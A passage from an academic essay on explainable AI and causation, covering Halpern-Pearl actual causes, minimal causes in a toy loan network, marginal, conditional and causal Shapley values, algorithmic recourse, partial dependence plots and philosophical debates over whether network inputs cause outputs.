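In any network that can produce the alternative output, changing all the inputs together can flip the output, so every input is either a cause or part of one. An applicant couldn't learn from this whether marriage affected the decision. Baron seems to exclude such groups from the sample list of causes. Otherwise, if input 1 is a cause on its own, inputs 1 and 4 would also count as a cause because changing them together can flip the output, and "there were no other causes" would be false.

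Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause has a condition that solves this problem. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the most recent version. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X really has the values x, and the outcome really happens.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not happen if we set X to x′ and held W at its actual values.
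- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller set contained in X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant facts out of causes. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. In the loan network, income and savings together meet all three conditions. Adding marriage gives a set that meets AC1 and AC2 but not AC3, because income and savings are enough by themselves. In *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper, Halpern and Pearl call any set that meets AC1 and AC2 a "sufficient cause", whether or not it is minimal. Baron's procedure finds sufficient causes in this sense.

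An input that the network ignores cannot belong to a minimal cause. If changing a set of inputs that includes it flips the output, making the same changes to only the other inputs also flips the output.

The variables in W matter when one event causes an outcome before another event can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so a simple test suggests that her throw made no difference. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. A network whose inputs can each be set separately doesn't need this step, because the inputs outside X already stay at their actual values. AC2 then requires only that changing X can flip the output.

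*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) applies this simpler form of the test to model inputs and also requires the set to be minimal. In the paper's example, an algorithm approves loans for people with a credit score above 700 and more than $3,000 in the bank. It turns down someone with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500. The balance is the only minimal cause. Changing the score and the balance together could also flip the output, but only because changing the balance alone can.

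### What minimality leaves out

Minimality can also remove inputs that the network uses. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) describes a Mr Jones who earns $32,000 and is refused a loan. He would have got it with an income of $35,000, or perhaps with $34,000 if he had also enrolled on an MBA. Suppose both are true, and that enrolling without a raise would not have been enough. Income is then a cause on its own, because changing it to $35,000 flips the output. The set containing income and education is therefore not minimal, so education isn't part of any cause. But if Mr Jones can get a raise of at most $2,000, he can get the loan only by enrolling as well.

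When inputs have more than two values, an input can drop out of the list of causes because an extreme change to another input would have been enough to flip the output. This didn't happen in the loan network because its inputs have only two values each. One way to deal with the problem is to restrict the values the variables can take. If the highest income we consider is $34,000, income can't flip the output alone, and education becomes part of a cause. *Causes and Explanations* mentions a more general form of the definition that specifies in advance which settings are allowed. A list of causes for Mr Jones should therefore state the range of values the analyst tried.

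Adding variables can also change what counts as a cause. In an example Halpern considers, someone drops a match in a forest and lightning strikes it, and either would have been enough to start the fire. On his definition, the match and the lightning together are a cause of the fire, but neither is a cause by itself. Now suppose the model also has variables for whether the fire started from the match only, from the lightning only, or from both. If we hold "match only" and "lightning only" at their actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire in the model, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself. Halpern thinks this is right if we care how the fire started or how intense it was.

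Adding extra variables would be harder to defend for the loan network. We could add "only income is low", "only savings are low" and "both are low", and make income a cause of the refusal in the same way. But raising income while savings stay low makes "only savings are low" true by definition, so we can't hold that variable at 0. The network just adds up the inputs, so it doesn't compute that variable as a separate step either. Halpern's extra variables make sense when they stand for something that really happens between the cause and the effect.

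Even part of a minimal cause can be a weak reason for an outcome. In another of Halpern's cases, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and there is no poison. The drinker would have died only if there had been poison and no antidote, so the antidote and the lack of poison together are a cause of the drinker's survival. Although the antidote is part of that cause, most people would not say that the bodyguard saved anyone. The loan refusal has the same logical form, because the network approves the loan only if two facts both change. Calling low savings part of the cause seems more natural there, probably because low savings would still be a real obstacle after the applicant got a raise.

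### One applicant or all applicants

The same network can have different minimal causes for different people. For the loan network they are:

| High income | High savings | Output | Minimal causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | refuse | income and savings together |
| 1 | 0 | refuse | savings |
| 0 | 1 | refuse | income |
| 1 | 1 | approve | income; savings |

For the approved applicant, income and savings are two separate causes, since losing either would have led to a refusal. For the applicant with high income and low savings, income isn't part of a cause, although the network uses it. So "there were no other causes" at the end of a list of causes applies only to one person's output, and doesn't mean that the network uses no other inputs.

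Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causes, such as "the fact that David smoked for 30 years caused him to get cancer last year". Woodward's definition of a direct cause suits general claims because it includes the phrase "at some value". By that definition, income alone is a direct cause of the loan network's output.

Baron holds the other inputs at their actual values, as in AC2, so his procedure finds actual causes. He says in a footnote that Woodward's definition is about repeatable types of event, and that a particular output can be such a type because the model could produce it many times. But running the same application many times doesn't change the savings entry, and changing income alone still won't flip the output.

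The older versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition are about particular outcomes, but they let the variables in W take values other than their actual ones. In the forest fire, they count the match and the lightning as separate causes, because each would have made the difference without the other. They would also count low income as a cause of our applicant's refusal. Halpern sees merit in both verdicts. It seems natural to call the lightning a cause, but the 2015 version can distinguish a fire that needed both the match and the lightning from one that needed only one of them. For an applicant, the 2015 version seems better, because someone who hears that low income caused the refusal may get a raise, apply again and be refused again.

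An auditor usually wants the general claim. Baron suggests that his procedure could check whether an input such as race is a cause in at least one case, if the output variable had a range of values instead of two. This wouldn't be enough for the loan network, whose output has only two values anyway. The auditor has to vary the other inputs, by either using Woodward's original wording or running Baron's procedure for every possible applicant. Both methods give the same result here, because an input is a direct cause on Woodward's wording if it is a cause on its own for at least one possible applicant.

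### How many tests are there?

Baron leaves open whether a computer could find all the causes in practice. Applying his procedure directly looks hopeless, because three inputs can be divided into groups in only five ways, but 20 inputs can be divided in about 5.2 × 10¹³.

Nearly all of this work is repetition. When we test a group, every input outside it keeps its actual value, so the result doesn't depend on how we grouped the other inputs. For example, the pair of income and savings gets the same result whether the remaining 18 inputs are in one group or 18. We therefore need to test each set of inputs only once, and 20 inputs have 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets.

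If all the inputs are yes/no, testing a set takes only one run of the network, with every input in the set flipped, because flipping only some of them would test a smaller set. A million runs of a small network take very little time. We can also avoid some runs by starting with the smallest sets and skipping any set that contains a cause we have already found, since it can't be minimal. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) use the same shortcut in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, in an algorithm for inputs that depend on one another.

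The number of values is a bigger obstacle than the number of groupings. If each of the 20 inputs has ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ possible applications. At a million runs per second, trying them all would take about three million years. An analyst can check a sample of values, but that can't rule out other causes. For some networks, an analyst can also prove that no value in a given range flips the output.

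The list of causes can also be very long. Suppose a network has 20 yes/no inputs and approves any applicant with at least ten inputs equal to 1. It refuses an applicant whose inputs are all 0. Any set of ten inputs is a minimal cause of that refusal, and there are 184,756 such sets.

Biradar and colleagues address this problem by converting the list into a score for each input. One of their scores is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest minimal cause that contains the input. An input that belongs to no minimal cause gets 0. In the loan network, the applicant's income and savings each get ½, and marriage gets 0. Another score depends on how many minimal causes an input belongs to. The scores are much shorter than the list, but they don't show which inputs work together. Two inputs with a score of ½ might form a minimal cause with each other, or each might form one with a different input.

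### Rules instead of lists

For the network with 20 inputs, the explanation "The network approves anyone with at least ten entries of 1, and you had none" would be more useful than either the scores or the 184,756 causes. Buijsman argues that explanations should take this form. He adopts Woodward's account, on which an explanation needs a generalisation as well as a counterfactual. For a network b, the generalisation is a rule G that gives approximately the same output as b for the actual input and for at least one other input where b's output is different.

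Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a rule. "If the baseball had been slower, the window would not have broken" is helpful because we can guess that a ball breaks glass above a certain speed. "If the Earth had been heavier, the window would not have broken" could be true, since the ball might have fallen to the ground before reaching the window, but it explains very little to someone who doesn't know why the Earth's mass matters.

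People can also guess the wrong rule. Baron writes in his summary of Sara's case that the bank turned her down partly because she was too young, but the change on her list makes her six years younger. Buijsman cites a study in which people saw an automated system's advice about insulin doses. Those who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better than those who got no explanation at identifying the relevant factor or predicting the system's behaviour. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting behaviour. Following the study's hypothesis, Buijsman suggests that the rules were too narrow, because each one applied to a single decision.

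White and d'Avila Garcez reach a similar conclusion and want explanations to include an equation that relates the inputs to the output. Without one, Mr Jones can't tell from his counterfactual whether his chances improve steadily as his income rises or jump at exactly $35,000. Their method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the network's behaviour near the person's actual inputs, then compares its predictions with the results of rerunning the network. In one case, changing a person's marital status to married moved the network's prediction to 0.57, while the equation gave 0.61. The difference of 0.04 measures how far the equation can be trusted for that change.

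Many rules can fit the same network, so Buijsman also asks what makes one explanation deeper than another. A complete table of a network's inputs and outputs would be perfectly accurate, but nobody would understand the network better after reading it. He looks for four qualities:

- **Abstractness.** One variable is more abstract than another if its actual value follows from the other's, but not the other way round. An image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but got it right when the shovel was red or blue. "The image is mostly yellow" is a more abstract explanation than a list of the yellow pixels, and it probably covers more images.
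- **Specificity.** An explanation should not include factors that are irrelevant to the case. A classifier might label a scene as a living room because it contains a table. "It contains a medium-sized object" is more abstract, but less helpful. When the two qualities conflict, Buijsman prefers the more specific explanation.
- **Accuracy.** The rule's predictions should be close to the network's outputs, which one can measure by their average squared difference.
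- **Breadth.** The rule should cover many cases, and if possible more than one network.

Abstractness removes marriage from the explanation of our applicant's refusal, as AC3 does. If income, savings and marriage are all 0, then income and savings are 0, but the reverse doesn't follow. We can go further and use a single variable for whether income and savings are both high. This isn't one of Baron's groups, because (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) all give it the same value. There are three ways to set it to "no", but all of them lead to a refusal, so the intervention isn't ambiguous for this output. In the larger network, the number of entries equal to 1 works the same way. It can be set to ten in 184,756 ways, all of which lead to an approval.

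Specificity is a less reliable guide to good explanations when either of two facts would have been enough for the outcome. By Buijsman's definition, "income was low" is more specific than "income or savings were low", because once we know that income was low, changing savings doesn't affect whether either statement is true. But "income was low" is a bad explanation of our applicant's refusal, since a higher income would not have changed the decision. We have to check that a rule gets the counterfactual right before we ask how specific it is.

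Buijsman's broader explanations need variables that are not inputs to the network. One classifier recognised a fish called a tench by the fingers in the picture, because anglers usually pose with the fish in their hands. A good explanation is that fingers and tench appeared together in the training images, so relying on fingers was an easy way to improve accuracy. The same explanation covers a hiring system that rejects women for engineering jobs. Representing this explanation in a causal model requires a variable for the network or for the data that shaped it. Intervening on that variable would mean training a new network on different images. Baron's procedure keeps the network fixed, so it can show that the fingers caused the label but not why the network relies on them.

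A short rule for a real network will usually be only approximately true, which matters if someone wants to contest a decision. An input may be missing from the rule because it has no effect, or because including it would have made the rule longer and only slightly more accurate. To find out which, one has to change that input, alone and together with others, and rerun the network.

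## Does "income" mean the applicant's income or the number entered?

When a bank tells an applicant that low income helped cause a refusal, "income" can refer to three things. It can be a world feature, in this case what the applicant really earns. It can be the value stored in the bank's computer, which someone typed in or copied from a payslip. Or it can be the argument of a mathematical function, the x₁ in f(x₁, x₂), which is not a fact about any person or machine.

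The applicant's income, the number entered, and the function's argument usually agree, so nobody needs to tell them apart. The distinction matters when one changes without the others. If a clerk typed 75,000 for an applicant who earns 100,000, correcting the record may change the output but not the salary. If the applicant gets a raise that the bank never hears about, the salary changes but the output doesn't. The value of f(100,000, 25,000) doesn't depend on whether anyone applies with those numbers.

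Baron's procedure changes the numbers entered and reruns the network, so the causes it finds are those numbers. But someone planning to earn more before applying again wants to know how their actual income affects the decision.

### Separate symbols for the person and the input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write X̃ⱼ for a true feature of the person or object, here the applicant's income, and Xⱼ for the corresponding input to the algorithm, here the number entered. In ordinary use, the causal order is X̃ⱼ → Xⱼ → Y, where Y is the algorithm's output, not the fact it is meant to predict. The true features may also affect one another or have common causes.

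Normally Xⱼ = X̃ⱼ. An intervention on an input replaces that equation with a constant. To work out the average effect on the output, let T be the inputs we set and "rest" the others:

1. Setting X_T to x_T cuts the arrows that run into those inputs from the true features. Nothing about the people changes.
2. The remaining inputs still copy the true features, so they keep the same joint distribution as before, including any correlations among themselves.
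3. The output is f applied to the fixed values and the remaining inputs, so its average is:

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is called the marginal expectation. We can calculate it from the function and the distribution of the remaining inputs, without knowing how the true features affect one another. The conditional expectation, E[f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T], averages over only the people who really have the values x_T.

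Setting the marriage entry to 1 is different from observing that an applicant is married. If we set the entry to 1 for all 100 applicants to the small loan network, 30% get a loan, compared with 50% of the applicants who are in fact married.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

This difference affects one of the most popular ways of scoring inputs. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the winnings of a team among its players. We add the players one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the total rises when they join, and average over all possible orders. For a prediction, the players are the inputs, and the amount to share is the difference between this person's output and the average output. The score of input i out of n inputs is:

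φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over all sets T of inputs that don't include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i, and v(T) is the expected output when only the inputs in T have their actual values.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate v(T). Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who developed the SHAP software in 2017, defined it with the conditional expectation, but used the marginal expectation as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that these attempts were a mistake because the marginal expectation was already the right quantity.

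Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. The second input, like marriage in the loan network, has no effect on the output. For someone with inputs (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two inputs.

| Inputs with known values | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
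|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we see that x₂ is 1, we can infer that x₁ and the output are also 1, but if we set x₂ to 1, x₁ could still be 0 or 1. With conditional expectations, whichever input comes first therefore gets the full 1/2, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/4. With marginal expectations, x₁ gets 1/2 in both orders and x₂ gets 0.

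A conditional Shapley value above zero doesn't show that a network uses an input. If an auditor found a conditional score of 1/4 for race, the network might still give race no weight. The marginal score avoids this problem, but it relies on input pairs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two methods in experiments with linear functions. They took the correct score for input j to be its coefficient times the distance of xⱼ from its average. They first simulated correlated Gaussian inputs, three and then ten, and set some coefficients to zero. They then used a dataset of 10,299 records of people's activities, measured with smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of its 561 features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and scored the inputs for a randomly chosen record. The marginal scores were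 closer to the correct scores in both the simulated and the real data.

This is weak evidence about which definition is right. For a linear function, an input's marginal contribution equals the target regardless of the order in which inputs are added, so the marginal method was certain to match the target, apart from errors in estimating averages. Someone who thinks related features should share credit would reject that target. The example with two equal inputs is a better argument, because it shows what goes wrong when we use conditional scores to find out what the network responds to.

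### Letting effects flow between features

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) discuss the distinction between true features and inputs but choose not to make it. They calculate v(T) by intervening on features in the world and letting the other features respond. Their method can therefore give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, if that feature affects one the model does use.

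Suppose a model receives the season and the temperature and predicts bicycle rentals. Its prediction doesn't depend on the season, and it rises by 100 rentals for each extra degree. The average temperature over the year is 15 °C. The temperature is 13 °C on a day in October, when 16 °C would be normal, and also on a day in December, when 6 °C would be normal. Both predictions are 200 rentals below average. (These numbers are invented.)

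| | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal scores, both days | 0 | −200 |
| Causal scores, October | +50 | −250 |
| Causal scores, December | −450 | +250 |

For December, setting the season first lowers the expected temperature from 15 °C to 6 °C and the prediction by 900. Setting the temperature to 13 °C then raises the prediction by 700. If we set the temperature first, the prediction falls by 200, and setting the season then changes nothing. Each variable's causal score is its average effect over these two orders.

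Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal scores for a model trained on real rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Temperature accounted for almost all of both predictions in the marginal scores, while the causal scores were split between season and temperature and differed between the two days. Most people would probably find the causal scores more natural, since 13 °C is cold for October and warm for December.

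Causal scores also depend on which feature causes which, unlike conditional scores. With the two inputs that are always equal, if the second feature causes the first in the world, setting the second to 1 makes the first 1 as well, and each gets a causal score of 1/4. If the first causes the second, or something else causes both, setting the second doesn't affect the first, and the causal scores are 1/2 and 0. The conditional scores are 1/4 each in all of these cases, because they measure how much learning about a feature would help someone guess the output, not a causal effect in the network or the world.

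Heskes and colleagues divide each causal score into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when we set a feature and the others keep their previous distribution, and the indirect effect is the further change when the distribution of the others shifts in response. For December, the season has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −450. Reporting the two parts separately seems essential, because an auditor who saw only the total could easily conclude that the model used the season as an input.

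Analysts also have to choose which orders to average over. Asymmetric Shapley values, which another group had proposed, use only orders in which causes come before their effects, so they give the season the full −900 for December. This may suit people who want to credit the root cause, but it can make the scores unstable. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two yes/no inputs is 1, and every combination of inputs is equally common. When the output is 1, each input gets a score of 1/4. If an analyst assumes the first feature comes before the second, the asymmetric scores jump to 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second.

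All these methods require some knowledge of causes in the world, which data on the features may not provide. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables …"*, gives an example in which X₁ and X₂ are each +1 or −1 at random and the output is X₂. If nothing connects the two features, changing X₁ has no effect on the output. But if X₂ is the product of X₁ and a third random sign, flipping X₁ always flips the output. X₁ and X₂ are statistically independent in both cases, so we could not distinguish the cases using any amount of data on these two features alone. Even if we knew which case was true, causal Shapley values would not differ between them. X₁ gets a score of 0 in both, because its effects on the average output cancel.

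### Different advice for the same applicant

The two meanings of "income" can lead to different advice for someone who wants to change a decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance, and we can assume it approves the loan if the total is at least $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000. In the example, people save 30% of their salary, so a higher salary leads to a higher balance.

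| Change | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only the salary entry | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise only the balance entry | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise only the salary entry, by less | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 |
| Earn more and save 30% of the raise | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

A salary of $85,000 would have been enough if "salary" means what the applicant earns, but not if it means the number entered. An applicant who relied on a counterfactual explanation that changes only the salary entry would conclude that they needed a raise of $25,000 a year, when $10,000 would be enough.

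To calculate the last row, we assume that the balance equals 0.3 times the salary plus a background amount that differs from person to person. This applicant's actual figures imply a background amount of $2,500. We then set the salary to $85,000 and recalculate the balance, which gives $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000. Karimi and colleagues propose using this kind of calculation to find the easiest set of interventions on a person's features that would change the decision.

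Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes don't affect any others. Otherwise the advice may call for a bigger change than necessary, as it does here, or may fail. For example, advice based on a model of rice yields might be to plant on higher ground. If each 100 metres of altitude makes the field 1 °C colder, the move might not improve the predicted yield at all.

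The more generous advice depends on the accuracy of the savings equation. If the applicant saves a share r of any raise, the raise they need is $25,000 / (1 + 5r). That is $10,000 if they save 30%, but about $16,700 if they save 10%. If a better-paid job means moving to a more expensive city, and their balance falls by a tenth of the raise, they need $50,000. Saving also takes time, so someone who applied again on the day of the raise would still be refused. A lender knows its own formula but can only estimate how a raise would change an applicant's finances, so it should make clear which claims in its explanation depend on that estimate.

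Sometimes it is also right to change only the entry. If the applicant earns $100,000 but a clerk typed $75,000, correcting the mistake leaves the balance at $25,000 and brings the total to $225,000. We shouldn't add savings from a raise, because there was no raise. Wachter and colleagues had this situation in mind when they defended treating inputs as independent.

Researchers often describe the choice as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". These labels are a little misleading, because advice about a raise requires both the lender's exact formula and a causal model of the applicant's finances. They also obscure the fact that conditional Shapley values match the correlations in the data but don't give the effect of changing anything. It is clearer to say whether the entry or the fact it records would change.

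### Reading effects in the world from a model

In all these cases, the effect was a change in the model's output. People may also want to use a model to learn about the outcome it predicts, such as whether pollution lowers house prices. A common tool is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. To make one, an analyst sets one input to the same value for everyone in the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Each point on the plot is one of these averages, which is a marginal expectation with that input fixed.

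Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for the plot is the same as one that Pearl had used to estimate causal effects from observational data. If X is the feature of interest and C stands for the other features, Pearl's back-door adjustment is:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_c E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

Here Y is the real outcome. The plot uses the model's prediction in place of E[Y | X = x, C = c], so we can read it as showing an effect in the world under three conditions:

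- The predictions are close to the true average outcome for each combination of features.
- None of the other features in C is an effect of X.
- C blocks every back-door path, which is a route between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Such a path usually runs through a common cause.

If Y is the model's own output, hidden common causes are not a concern because, as Zhao points out, the inputs completely determine the output. The same curve can therefore correctly describe how changing an entry affects the prediction even if it is wrong about how changing the feature affects the outcome.

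Zhao and Hastie describe a model that uses students' grades to predict how many hours they studied. Raising a grade in the data raises the prediction, but a teacher who gives a student a few extra points doesn't change how long that student studied. They also discuss a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The hospital had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Entering "asthma" lowered the predicted risk, but that doesn't mean asthma protects people from pneumonia, and a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could put these patients in danger.

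The conditions are hard to check in real data. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model on house prices in 506 areas of Boston and plotted the predicted prices against nitrogen oxide pollution. The predictions hardly changed until pollution reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where they dropped. Treating the drop as an effect of pollution requires assuming that pollution doesn't affect any of the other inputs and that no common cause of pollution and prices is missing from them. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

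In their raw data, houses farther from the city's employment centres cost more. But when the other inputs were held fixed, the model's predicted prices fell with distance, especially very close to the centres. Distance may affect prices partly through other inputs, such as crime, so the plot of these predictions shows at most its direct effect.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when changing a model's input reveals a direct cause in the world. They use the average change in the prediction when a yes/no input goes from 0 to 1, which is the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot. They prove that this average change is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold. The model must reproduce the true probabilities exactly, there must be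 no unobserved variables, no input may be an effect of the outcome, and the statistical independences in the data must match those implied by the causal graph.

Missing variables weaken this result. Ice cream sales can help a model predict drownings if the model has no input for the weather, so changing the sales figure changes the prediction. Cheng and colleagues show that when a direct cause is missing, its observed causes and effects can stand in for it, but other features may also appear to be causes when they aren't. If none of the inputs is a cause or effect of the missing direct cause, they don't think the method can support any causal conclusions.

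The theorem also seems to require that effects don't cancel out. Suppose an outcome occurs when a person has exactly one of two features, and 20% of people have both, 10% only the first, 30% only the second and 40% neither. Changing the first feature always changes the outcome, so that feature is a direct cause. Adding it produces the outcome in people without the second feature and prevents it in people with the second feature. Each group is half of the population, so the average effect is zero. These figures meet the theorem's other conditions. An analyst should therefore look at the changes for individual people as well as the average.

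### Does every explanation need the true causal model?

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that researchers in explainable AI disagree because they have not tried to find the causal model that would determine whether an explanation is correct. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them), two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two are about decisions (why this decision was made, and why it would differ if the input had been different).

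An answer counts as accurate and complete if it is exactly what the true structural causal model predicts. Karimi then states two theorems:

- Sufficiency: someone with full access to the true model can answer all six questions accurately and completely.
- Necessity: any model that differs from the true one in an equation, or in the distribution of its background factors, gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six.

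Sufficiency follows almost directly from the definition of a correct answer. Necessity depends on the assumption that any two different models in the class give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Under that assumption, a model that differs from the true one must answer at least one of them wrong, so the theorem adds very little to the assumption.

The assumption can also fail. Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1. One model has the equation X = U and another has X = 1 − U. The equations differ, but every question about X has the same answer in both models, including what would happen if someone set X. We would have to exclude such pairs, or treat the coding of the coin as part of the answer.

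Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology, and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers use as a standard although they rarely have access to it. This is a reasonable defence of having a standard, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation needs the true causal model of the world, because the necessity theorem is about answering all six questions. An auditor can establish that marriage has no effect on the loan network by changing the entries and rerunning it, without knowing why married applicants are more likely to have high incomes and savings. To explain why most of the successful applicants were married, the auditor would need to know about the applicants' lives.

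The theorems also assume a given set of variables. In the family spending example, rent was a direct cause of the quality of the meals in one correct model but not in the other, so asking for "the true causal model" doesn't tell us which to use. Karimi accepts that there is no single correct way to divide a system into variables, and that even a perfect causal model of pixels would not help people until someone translated it into concepts they understand. The paper therefore calls for research on finding suitable concepts as well as the relations between them.

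Karimi also acknowledges that several causal graphs can fit the same data equally well, and that hidden common causes can mislead the methods for choosing among them. The paper recommends partial models that people improve as they learn more, and accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect a pattern or a bias.

### Is a network a cause of anything?

Some philosophers doubt that inputs cause outputs at all. Buijsman based his 2022 account of explanation on Woodward's causal theory, but he argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine-learning systems are abstract mathematical objects and so, strictly speaking, contain no causes.

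He gives two reasons. First, a trained system approximates a mathematical function, and people who ask for an explanation want to understand that function rather than the electrical processes that compute it. Second, a system is software, which many philosophers think of as an abstract specification. The same program can run on many machines, and we can say that one of them ran it incorrectly, which would make no sense if the program were just whatever that machine did.

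Buijsman thinks the usual methods are still useful despite this. An output still depends on the inputs, since a different input could give a different output. He goes through Woodward's conditions for an intervention and concludes that changes to a network's inputs meet all of them once we remove the word "cause". Analysts could keep using structural equations and rerunning networks.

It is hard to say why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse. The loan network approves only applicants with high income and high savings, so if it had approved our applicant, their income and savings entries would both have been 1. We can correctly infer the entries from the approval, but the approval doesn't explain them. The equations alone don't account for this difference, because we can use them to reason in either direction.

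Buijsman answers that software has to run in a certain order. Any computer reads the inputs before it calculates the output, and overwriting the output doesn't change the inputs. He allows that the direction of explanation may come from the causal order of these physical steps. But this concedes much of what a defender of causal explanation wants. If we need the physical process to determine the direction of explanation, it is hard to see why the explanation should leave out causes.

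The order of the steps doesn't by itself show what depends on what, either. A computer may read the marriage entry before it calculates the loan network's total, even though the total doesn't depend on that entry. It may also read the income entry before the savings entry, which doesn't depend on it. To find out which steps matter, we have to ask what would happen if someone changed them, and that is an ordinary causal question about a running computer.

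The mathematical view is more convincing for general limits on what a system can do. Buijsman's example is a theorem that no system can satisfy three statistical definitions of fairness between groups at once, except in special cases, such as when the groups have equal rates of the outcome. If an engineer wants to know why a system that is fair by one definition is unfair by another, the theorem may be the whole explanation, because no change to the inputs or the hardware would remove the conflict.

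A particular refusal is different, because it is an event that happened on a particular computer. Suppose an applicant has high income and high savings, and a memory fault changes the income entry from 1 to 0 before the network runs. The function gives an approval for (1, 1), so an explanation of this refusal has to include the fault, which the applicant would have good reason to want corrected. When the hardware and software work properly, changing an entry has the same effect on the computer's output as on the function's, so the dispute rarely affects the results of an audit.

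## What if the inputs cannot be changed one at a time?

We test whether low savings caused a refusal by changing the savings entry and leaving the others alone. This is easy in the small loan network because each input records a separate fact. Many real networks receive inputs that depend on one another, so changing a single entry may produce a description of a person who could not exist.

### Three kinds of dependence

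Inputs that are merely correlated can still be changed one at a time. In the bank's records, married applicants are more likely to have both high income and high savings, but an auditor can change only the marriage entry, and an applicant can marry without getting any richer.

The features that the inputs record may also affect one another, as when a higher salary leads to a larger bank balance. Each can still be changed separately. An auditor can raise the salary entry alone, and an applicant could spend the whole raise, leaving the balance unchanged. We only have to decide whether to let the balance change with the salary or hold it fixed.

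The third kind of dependence is a logical or arithmetical constraint. Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Someone who is 1.60 m tall and weighs 64 kg has a BMI of 25, which cannot change while their height and weight stay the same.

The way programmers code categories creates similar constraints. A network can't do arithmetic with the word "renter", so programmers often use a one-hot code, which has an entry for each category and puts a 1 in the entry that applies and a 0 in the others. If the categories are owner, renter and other, a renter is (0, 1, 0). Three yes/no entries have eight possible combinations, but only the three with a single 1 represent a category.

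Of the three kinds of dependence, only a constraint makes it impossible to change one feature of a person by itself. But none of them stops us from changing one entry in the network's input. We can enter a BMI of 31 with a height of 1.60 m and a weight of 64 kg, which give a BMI of 25, and the network will still calculate an output.

### What has to be independent?

The Pearl-Woodward framework allows the variables in a set to be statistically dependent, although Baron mistakenly writes that it assumes they are all independent. In the grill model, a higher gas level goes with a higher flame, and a rule against correlated variables would exclude almost every cause and effect.

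As Dong sets them out, Woodward's conditions require the *intervention* to be statistically independent of the effect's other causes. A barometer's needle and the air pressure can still be correlated to any degree before someone moves the needle.

The variables themselves must be independently fixable, which means it must be logically possible to set each one while holding the others fixed, even if no one can do so in practice. Dong repeats Woodward's example of how doubling the moon's distance from the earth would affect the tides. Perhaps no physically possible process could change the distance without disturbing something else, but we can still use Newton's laws to work out what the tides would do. We have no law for working out what would happen to a person whose BMI changed while their height and weight did not.

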